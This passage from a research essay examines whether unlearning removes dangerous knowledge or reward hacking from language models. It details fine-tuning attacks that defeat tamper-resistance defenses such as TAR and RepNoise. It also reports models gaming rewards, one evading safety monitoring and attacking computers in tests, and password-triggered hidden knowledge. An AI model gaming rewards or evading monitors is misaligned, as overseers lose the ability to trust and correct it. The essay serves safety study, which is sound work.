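Rosati and colleagues took models protected by earlier methods and retrained them at several learning rates. The table shows how many steps each needed to score above 60% on WMDP's biology questions, averaged over three seeds.

| Model | Rate 0.000001 | 0.000005 | 0.00001 | 0.00003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 93 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| RepNoise | over 510 | 40 | 30 | 33 |
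| TAR | over 510 | 126 | 66 | 66 |
| NPO | over 510 | 66 | 40 | 46 |
| NPO with SAM | over 510 | 73 | 43 | 63 |

At the lowest learning rate, the TAR model reached only 31% after 510 steps, and a researcher who tried no other rate could easily have concluded that the biology knowledge was gone. At five times that rate, the same model passed 60% in 126 steps. SAM added little to NPO, except perhaps at the highest rate, where the results varied a good deal between seeds.

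The original Llama is not a fair control because it started at 48% and needed only 12 more points to reach 60%. Rosati and colleagues also retrained a model from O'Brien and colleagues that had been pretrained on data passed through the stronger biology filter. At the highest learning rate, it took 126 steps to reach 60%, about twice as many as TAR or NPO with SAM and nearly four times as many as RepNoise. At a rate of 0.00001, it had not reached 60% after 510 steps. The comparison is rough because the filtered model is not a Llama model, but it suggests that the protected models retained something that filtering keeps out. The filtered model also started at 41%, well above the 25% expected from guessing, while TAR started at 29%. A score close to 25% may therefore indicate over-suppression rather than successful removal.

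Deeb and Roger ran their held-out test on a RepNoise model that its developers provided. They had to search a wider range of learning rates and training lengths than for other methods, but the retrained model was then as accurate on material left out of the retraining as the original model given the same retraining, so RepNoise had left the answers in the weights.

Qi and colleagues found that much smaller changes could defeat both RepNoise and TAR. The original RepNoise evaluation used the training examples in a fixed order. When Qi and colleagues shuffled them and repeated each attack with five random seeds, the most successful runs at two of three learning rates made the model almost as harmful as an unprotected one. For TAR, they repeated three of the original attacks. Two had reportedly failed completely, and the third had reached about 45%. The best of five runs exceeded 60% for all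 three.

They also found that some attacks on TAR failed because the gradients were enormous in the first few steps, which probably threw the weights far off course and broke the model. The usual remedy for unstable training is a warmup, in which the learning rate starts near zero and rises gradually. When they used 100 warmup steps, instead of the 30 in one of the original attacks, and then gradually lowered the learning rate, the loss fell smoothly and the model consistently regained most of its accuracy. So TAR had apparently made the start of fine-tuning unstable without removing the underlying capability.

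TAR was also weak against LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledged that TAR's protection against such methods varied, and Qi and colleagues confirmed that LoRA largely defeated it when the other settings were unchanged. The simulated attacks had trained the model to resist particular kinds of fine-tuning, and this resistance did not reliably extend to other kinds.

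Averages can hide such failures, and an attacker needs only one attack that works. If six of 26 attacks brought the model back to 65% and the other twenty left it at 26%, the average would be 35%, about the same as TAR's reported result. By Qi and colleagues' count, 20 of the 28 biology attacks in an earlier version of the TAR paper used the same fine-tuning approach and dataset with different settings.

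Some of the content came back without any dangerous text in the retraining data. Fine-tuning the TAR model on text that its training was meant to preserve restored most of its accuracy on the biology questions. Fine-tuning the RepNoise model on 100 harmless examples brought back much of its harmful behavior, though this partly reflects its willingness to answer. An earlier TAR model's accuracy rose from about 25% to over 45% without any retraining when Qi and colleagues put the questions in Llama's standard chat format and extracted the answers from the full responses.

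*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) tests TAR and SEAM, a 2025 method that tries to make harmful fine-tuning backfire, and concludes that such defenses are susceptible to simple attacks.

### Telling resistance from removal

Suppose the corrected coding model relearns the equality trick no faster than a control that never hacked, or even much more slowly. A researcher can run four checks, on both the corrected model and the control, to find out whether correction removed the trick or only made the model hard to retrain.

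They should first vary the learning rate, warmup, optimizer, batch size and random seed, and try LoRA as well as training all the weights. The optimizer can matter even when a model has no special protection against relearning. At a learning rate of 0.00001, the Llama model treated only with ELM passed 60% after about 26 steps with AdamW, but reached only 29% after 765 steps with Muon. If any ordinary setting makes the corrected model relearn much faster than the control, the slow runs were misleading.

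The researcher should also check during each run that the model can still write ordinary code and predict ordinary text. Rosati and colleagues count the steps until a model either reaches 60% or breaks down, defined as a doubling of its perplexity. A count of 10 can mean very fast relearning in one model and immediate collapse in another. Collapse is a good outcome for a developer trying to stop an attacker, but it doesn't show whether the model had retained the trick. Very large gradients in the first few steps are a reason to try a longer warmup.

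Next, the researcher can test details that the retraining doesn't teach, such as the code words described earlier, because this check doesn't depend on speed. If none of these details return, the protection may have stopped the retraining from working, so the researcher should confirm that the model learned the code words it was shown.

The third check is to disturb the weights before retraining. Resistance of the kind in TAR or SpecDef depends on a particular arrangement of the weights, which a change might break. Random noise can't put missing content back. If V stands for the forgotten details and the noise is independent of them,

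I(V; disturbed weights) ≤ I(V; original weights).

The researcher could disturb the weights slightly before retraining by adding a little noise, shrinking them a little, or resetting one layer at a time. If the details then return sooner than they did without the disturbance, and the control doesn't speed up in the same way, the original slowness came from how the weights were arranged and not from missing content.

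The researcher should start with small disturbances and see how the relearning time changes, because a large one can erase the content the test is meant to detect. Lee and colleagues used the same kind of damage, followed by repair, to make relearning slower. Noise may also be too crude for a model like SpecDef's. Rosati and colleagues tried rescaling its weights and storing them at lower precision, and both immediately made the model numerically unstable. Finding adjacent layers with nothing nonlinear between them and multiplying them together is safer, because this leaves the outputs unchanged.

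Finally, the researcher can teach both models something unrelated that neither has learned before, such as opening every program with an odd comment. In an invented example, the corrected model takes 300 steps to learn the trick and the control takes 120, so the corrected model appears to have negative savings. But the comment takes the corrected model 250 steps and the control only 50. The corrected model is five times slower at learning something new and only two and a half times slower at learning the trick. If the general slowdown affects both tasks equally,

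adjusted savings = 1 − (300/120) / (250/50) = 50%.

The slowdown could therefore hide a substantial trace of the trick. Equal slowdown is a strong assumption, so it would be better to average over several unrelated habits that are about as hard to learn as the trick. This check also misses resistance aimed at a single behavior, which is what TAR attempts. If the model learns the comment at normal speed but relearns the trick slowly, the cause could be targeted resistance or over-suppression, and the other checks have to distinguish them.

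Removal becomes a much more plausible explanation if the corrected model matches the control across a wide range of settings, recovers no untaught details, doesn't relearn faster after small disturbances, and learns other things normally. These results still wouldn't prove removal, because an untried setting might reveal a difference.

### Resistance and reward hacking

The experiments described here tested dangerous knowledge, harmful answers and gender identification, not reward hacking. Extending TAR to reward hacking would require simulating a different kind of attack, since the hack is most likely to return through RL. With one attack per round, 750 rounds of 64 steps come to 48,000 simulated training steps. If each were an RL step with 256 programs, the model would have to write more than 12 million programs. Simulating supervised fine-tuning would take less compute, but the protection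 might well fail under RL, since it did not carry over reliably even to LoRA.

A company that plans to keep training its coding model also has less use for resistance than one that publishes its weights. SpecDef slows all learning, so it would hinder useful training as well as relearning of the trick. If targeted resistance worked under RL, it could keep the trick from returning on flawed tests, which might reasonably be enough for the company. But it would also make the relearning test less informative about whether correction had removed the trick, and the protection could fail when the company next changed its optimizer or learning rate.

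## Whether fast return matters when the model's internals cannot be judged

The company may never find out whether correction removed the equality trick, because it may have no suitable control and probes may give conflicting results. It can still measure how many steps of retraining bring the trick back. Whether that number is useful by itself depends on what happens to the model next.

Deeb and Roger designed their test to detect removal, but they acknowledge that removal is more than safety strictly requires, since making information hard to reach might be enough. They aim for removal anyway because researchers have overestimated how well models resist jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals. They match relearning time to the threat of someone with little computing power who wants to make a model useful again at a forgotten task, and direct prompting to the threat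 of information that a model reveals in ordinary use.

### The case for using speed as a forecast

One reader who commented on *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM*, Roger's post about that paper, imagined a magic scalpel that cuts everything about Harry Potter out of a model. The cut might leave a hole of exactly the right shape for a little fine-tuning on Harry Potter to restore everything. A fast return would then be misleading evidence that the knowledge had survived. Someone, apparently Roger, replied that the model might not be any safer, because if fine-tuning can easily restore the knowledge, a person who wants to misuse the model may be able to restore it too.

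Sondej, Yang and Windys (2025, *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective*) apply similar reasoning to tendencies such as deceptiveness. They argue that RL can only reinforce what a model already does, so developers should eradicate unwanted tendencies before RL begins. A commenter (probably Roger again, since a reply mentions "your paper with Aghyad Deeb") objected that getting a model to never try anything bad is a behavioral goal, and asked why ordinary refusal training wouldn't be enough. Sondej agreed that suppression would be enough if it were robust, but he expects further training to disturb it. He suspects that when unrelated training wears away good behavior, the bad behavior was "only being disabled, not removed".

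He therefore wants something stronger than suppression, and he ranks removal from the weights equally with resistance to attacks that take little effort. The two may well be worth about the same to someone who expects the model to be trained further.

Developers keep training their models, and the rewards they use have flaws. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the code editor company Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on the reactions of real users. Cursor can release a new version as often as every five hours. At first, the training pipeline discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid call to a tool, such as a command for reading a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which spared it the penalty for failing. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky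 edits, because the reward did not penalize it for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed both problems and changed the training.

A company that has found one flawed test should probably expect others. Cursor's *Composer 2.5*, a post about a later version, reports training on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as before and warns that creating tasks on this scale can lead to unexpected reward hacking. *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, a post by researchers at Anthropic, describes training a model on 80 production environments they knew were hackable.

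### The case against

The commenter on the post by Sondej and colleagues thought developers would do better to look harder for bad behavior, repair their RL environments and build new ones where bad behavior is easy to notice, though he said large enough gains from unlearning could change his mind. His advice applies whether or not a model has hacked before, because a repaired environment protects every model that trains in it.

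Relearning speed also measures only one known behavior, and the next problem may be a different one. The speed at which Composer returned to broken tool calls would not have reliably predicted when it would start avoiding edits. After repairing a reward model, Baldo and colleagues concluded that a policy is likely to find other ways to exploit a reward once developers correct specific biases, so developers have to look for new exploits during training.

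Relearning speed is also weak evidence of what a model will do in unfamiliar situations. The Anthropic model trained on hackable environments carried out unauthorized cyberattacks in simulated tests and tried to evade safety monitoring, though the researchers found no evidence of self-preservation or research sabotage. Two coding models might both return to the equality trick after 60 steps, while only one would attack another computer to finish a task.

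Some changes during training aren't tied to a particular exploit. OpenAI found that its models reasoned more about how a scenario was rewarded, graded or overseen over the course of some RL training aimed at capabilities, both in games and in tests of alignment and capability. In another post, OpenAI notes that training checkpoints of several frontier models reason about what the grader will reward without special prompting. Counting the steps until one exploit returns would not measure this habit.

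A different measurement may do better than relearning time. Beigi and colleagues scored reasoning about exploits and compared the score with misaligned answers to questions unrelated to coding. Across saved checkpoints, the score accounted for 77% of the variation in misalignment, and it started to rise about 45 steps before misalignment did. Both rose during training, so the correlation may partly reflect a shared trend. But nobody seems to have shown even a correlation like this for relearning time.

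Skeptics could add two arguments that none of these researchers makes. One is that relearning speed doesn't matter if nobody is going to retrain the model. The other is that correcting the old model more thoroughly would gain the company little if a model that never hacked would also learn the trick early in the next training run. Each argument is right in some circumstances and wrong in others, depending on what the company does with the model.

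### When the weights stay fixed

If the company releases the model as a service and never changes its weights, the company needs to know how often the model hacks as it is. Neither the relearning time nor its ratio to a control's should decide whether the model is safe to release.

Relearning speed could badly mislead the company here, as an invented example shows. One model returns to the trick after 10 steps, compared with 160 for its control, but uses it in only one of a million programs. Another takes 160 steps, the same as its control, but uses the trick in 0.5% of programs. If customers request 200,000 programs a day, the first model uses the trick about once every five days, while the second, which looks better by both measures of relearning, uses it 1,000 times a day.

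Published evaluations of finished models measure hack rates directly. *Reward Hacking*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that on coding problems that are impossible to solve honestly, the model hacked 37.5% of the time, compared with 45% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. With a prompt discouraging hacks, the rates were 20% and 37.5%, respectively. These problems push models toward cheating, so ordinary rates should be much lower. Still, the comparison concerns models that customers can use, not versions that someone might train later.

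A model's behavior can change even when its weights are fixed. In the text games of *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, models that remembered an exploit from an earlier game kept using it. If the coding model will keep a memory across tasks, the company could count how many tasks the model completes before its first hack, or clear the memory between tasks.

The company should also consider hidden triggers. In the comments under *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM*, someone who again appears to be Roger worried that if developers ever made models truly resistant to fine-tuning, a model might show no knowledge of dangerous information on most prompts but produce it when the prompt contains a password. Nobody without the password could extract the information, even with full access to the weights. Such a model would pass a relearning test and still be dangerous on the day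 of release. But if a model relearned much faster than a well-matched control, that would be a good reason to spend longer looking for prompts that reveal the hidden information.

### When the developer continues RL

If the company plans more RL, it should compare the absolute relearning time with the length of the planned run. The ratio of relearning time to a control's can lead to the opposite conclusion. In these invented cases, the company plans 1,000 steps of RL on tests that turn out to have the old flaw.

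| Corrected model relearns the trick | Never-hacking control learns it | Speed-up | Result of the 1,000-step run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 steps | 50 steps | 1 | Either model would hack |
| 300 steps | 3,000 steps | 10 | Only the corrected model would hack |
| 5,000 steps | 50,000 steps | 10 | Neither model would hack |

By the ratio, the first correction was perfect and the third left savings of 90%. But the first model will be hacking by step 50, and the third will finish the run without hacking. The second and third cases have the same ratio, but only the second gives the company a reason to replace the corrected model with one that never hacked. In the first case a replacement would not help, so the company has to repair the tests.

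A control is therefore still useful for deciding whether to replace the model, but the company needs to know how long the control takes to learn the behavior as well as the ratio. The choice of control depends on which models the company could train instead, which is easier to determine than which reference model defines removal.

The measurement should use the planned run's training recipe and similar problems, because *From Rebound to Remedy* found that hacking returned sooner when honest solutions earned less reward. An average relearning time may also be the wrong summary, because some runs may learn to solve problems honestly and never hack, as apparently happened in some of Wong and colleagues' runs on easy problems. If four of ten trial runs hack within 1,000 steps, the company can estimate the risk of hacking within that time at about 40%, even though it has no relearning time for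 the other six.

Beigi and colleagues estimate the absolute time to regular hacking without retraining the model. In their forecasts, regular hacking was about 20 steps away when the reasoning score was around 0.55, about 40 steps away at 0.35, and more than 60 steps away at 0.15. Their corrected model scored about 0.73 and returned to hacking after 22 steps, which roughly fits. That was 7.5 times as fast as the original model, but the ratio would add little for a company planning a run of several hundred steps. The forecasts come from one set of tasks and exploits, so another company would have to calibrate them on its own set.

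Absolute time also matters because it limits how long people have to notice a problem. In a system like Cursor's that makes one RL update every five hours, hacking that returns after 22 updates reaches users in about four and a half days, while hacking that returns after 164 updates takes about five weeks. A team that reviews samples of the model's work once a week could easily miss the first but should catch the second. Jackson and colleagues don't say how many updates Composer gets in each cycle, and its batches are probably much larger than those in the experiments, so these times are not estimates for Composer.

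A short relearning time is a stronger reason to act than a long one is to feel reassured. If the equality trick returns in 50 steps, the company knows it has a problem whenever the flaw is present. But even if the trick takes 5,000 steps to return, the model could still discover another exploit in the first 100.

### When customers fine-tune the model

A company that lets customers fine-tune its model doesn't choose the data, but it can limit the size of each job, screen the examples and test the result. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) describes alignment as often fragile under later fine-tuning, and the experiments on refusals suggest that even well-meaning customers could do damage. The company should again rely mainly on the absolute time the trick takes to return, measured separately for data that teach it and for ordinary customer data.

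Suppose that when trained on examples of the trick, the corrected model starts using it after 5 steps and a control that never hacked starts after 6. The ratio is close to 1, but any customer who wants a cheating model can have one almost immediately. Using the control instead would not help, so the company has to screen the training data. Now suppose that on ordinary data, the trick returns after 4,000 steps in the corrected model and would take 80,000 to appear in the control. This 20-fold speed-up makes no difference if the largest job the company allows is 2,000 steps.

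If the company raised its limit to 10,000 steps, honest customers could end up with a cheating model they had not asked for. The company might then add protection during fine-tuning. *Selective Generalization* reports that mixing alignment data into the training set was not enough to prevent misalignment, but penalizing how much the model's predictions changed on that kind of data worked better than more sophisticated methods. The company can impose this penalty as long as it runs the fine-tuning itself.

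### When anyone can download the weights

Someone who downloads the weights can leave out the penalty and train for as long as they can afford. The commenter on Roger's post who worried about passwords called lasting resistance to fine-tuning "hopeless" against an attacker with full access and decent resources. So a model that is merely slow to retrain won't stay safe for long, and the company can't recall the weights when somebody finds a faster method.

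The ratio is more useful here than in the other settings because the company doesn't know how long people will train the model. The comparison model also has to be different. An attacker who wants a dangerous capability can already start from any other public model, so the company should compare its model with whichever of those attackers could retrain most cheaply today.

The following calculation, which comes from none of these researchers, shows why the ratio matters. Suppose that attackers' budgets range from K_min to K_max training steps and that they are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, with as many attackers between 100 and 1,000 steps as between 1,000 and 10,000. The release helps those who can afford to retrain the new model but not the best existing one. If both retraining times fall within the range of budgets, the share of such attackers is

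share = log(T_existing / T_released) / log(K_max / K_min).

The numerator depends only on the ratio of the two retraining times. Suppose budgets range from 10 to 1,000,000 steps, and one model takes 300 steps to retrain when the best existing model takes 315. Releasing it newly gives the capability to only about 0.4% of attackers. If another model takes 5,000 steps when the best existing one takes 500,000, releasing it newly gives the capability to 40% of attackers. A company that looked only at absolute times would wrongly release the second model rather than the first.

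The real spread of attackers' budgets is unknown, and the formula fails outside the assumed range. If every attacker can run a million steps, neither release makes a difference, and if no attacker can run more than 100, both are safe.

Deliberate misuse of the equality trick is probably the smaller worry, because people who download a coding model are more likely to revive the trick by accident, through RL on their own flawed tests. The same formula can cover this case, with the lengths of their training runs in place of attackers' budgets. The comparison model is then the never-hacking version that the company could have released instead, so the company needs the ordinary speed-up over a matched control.
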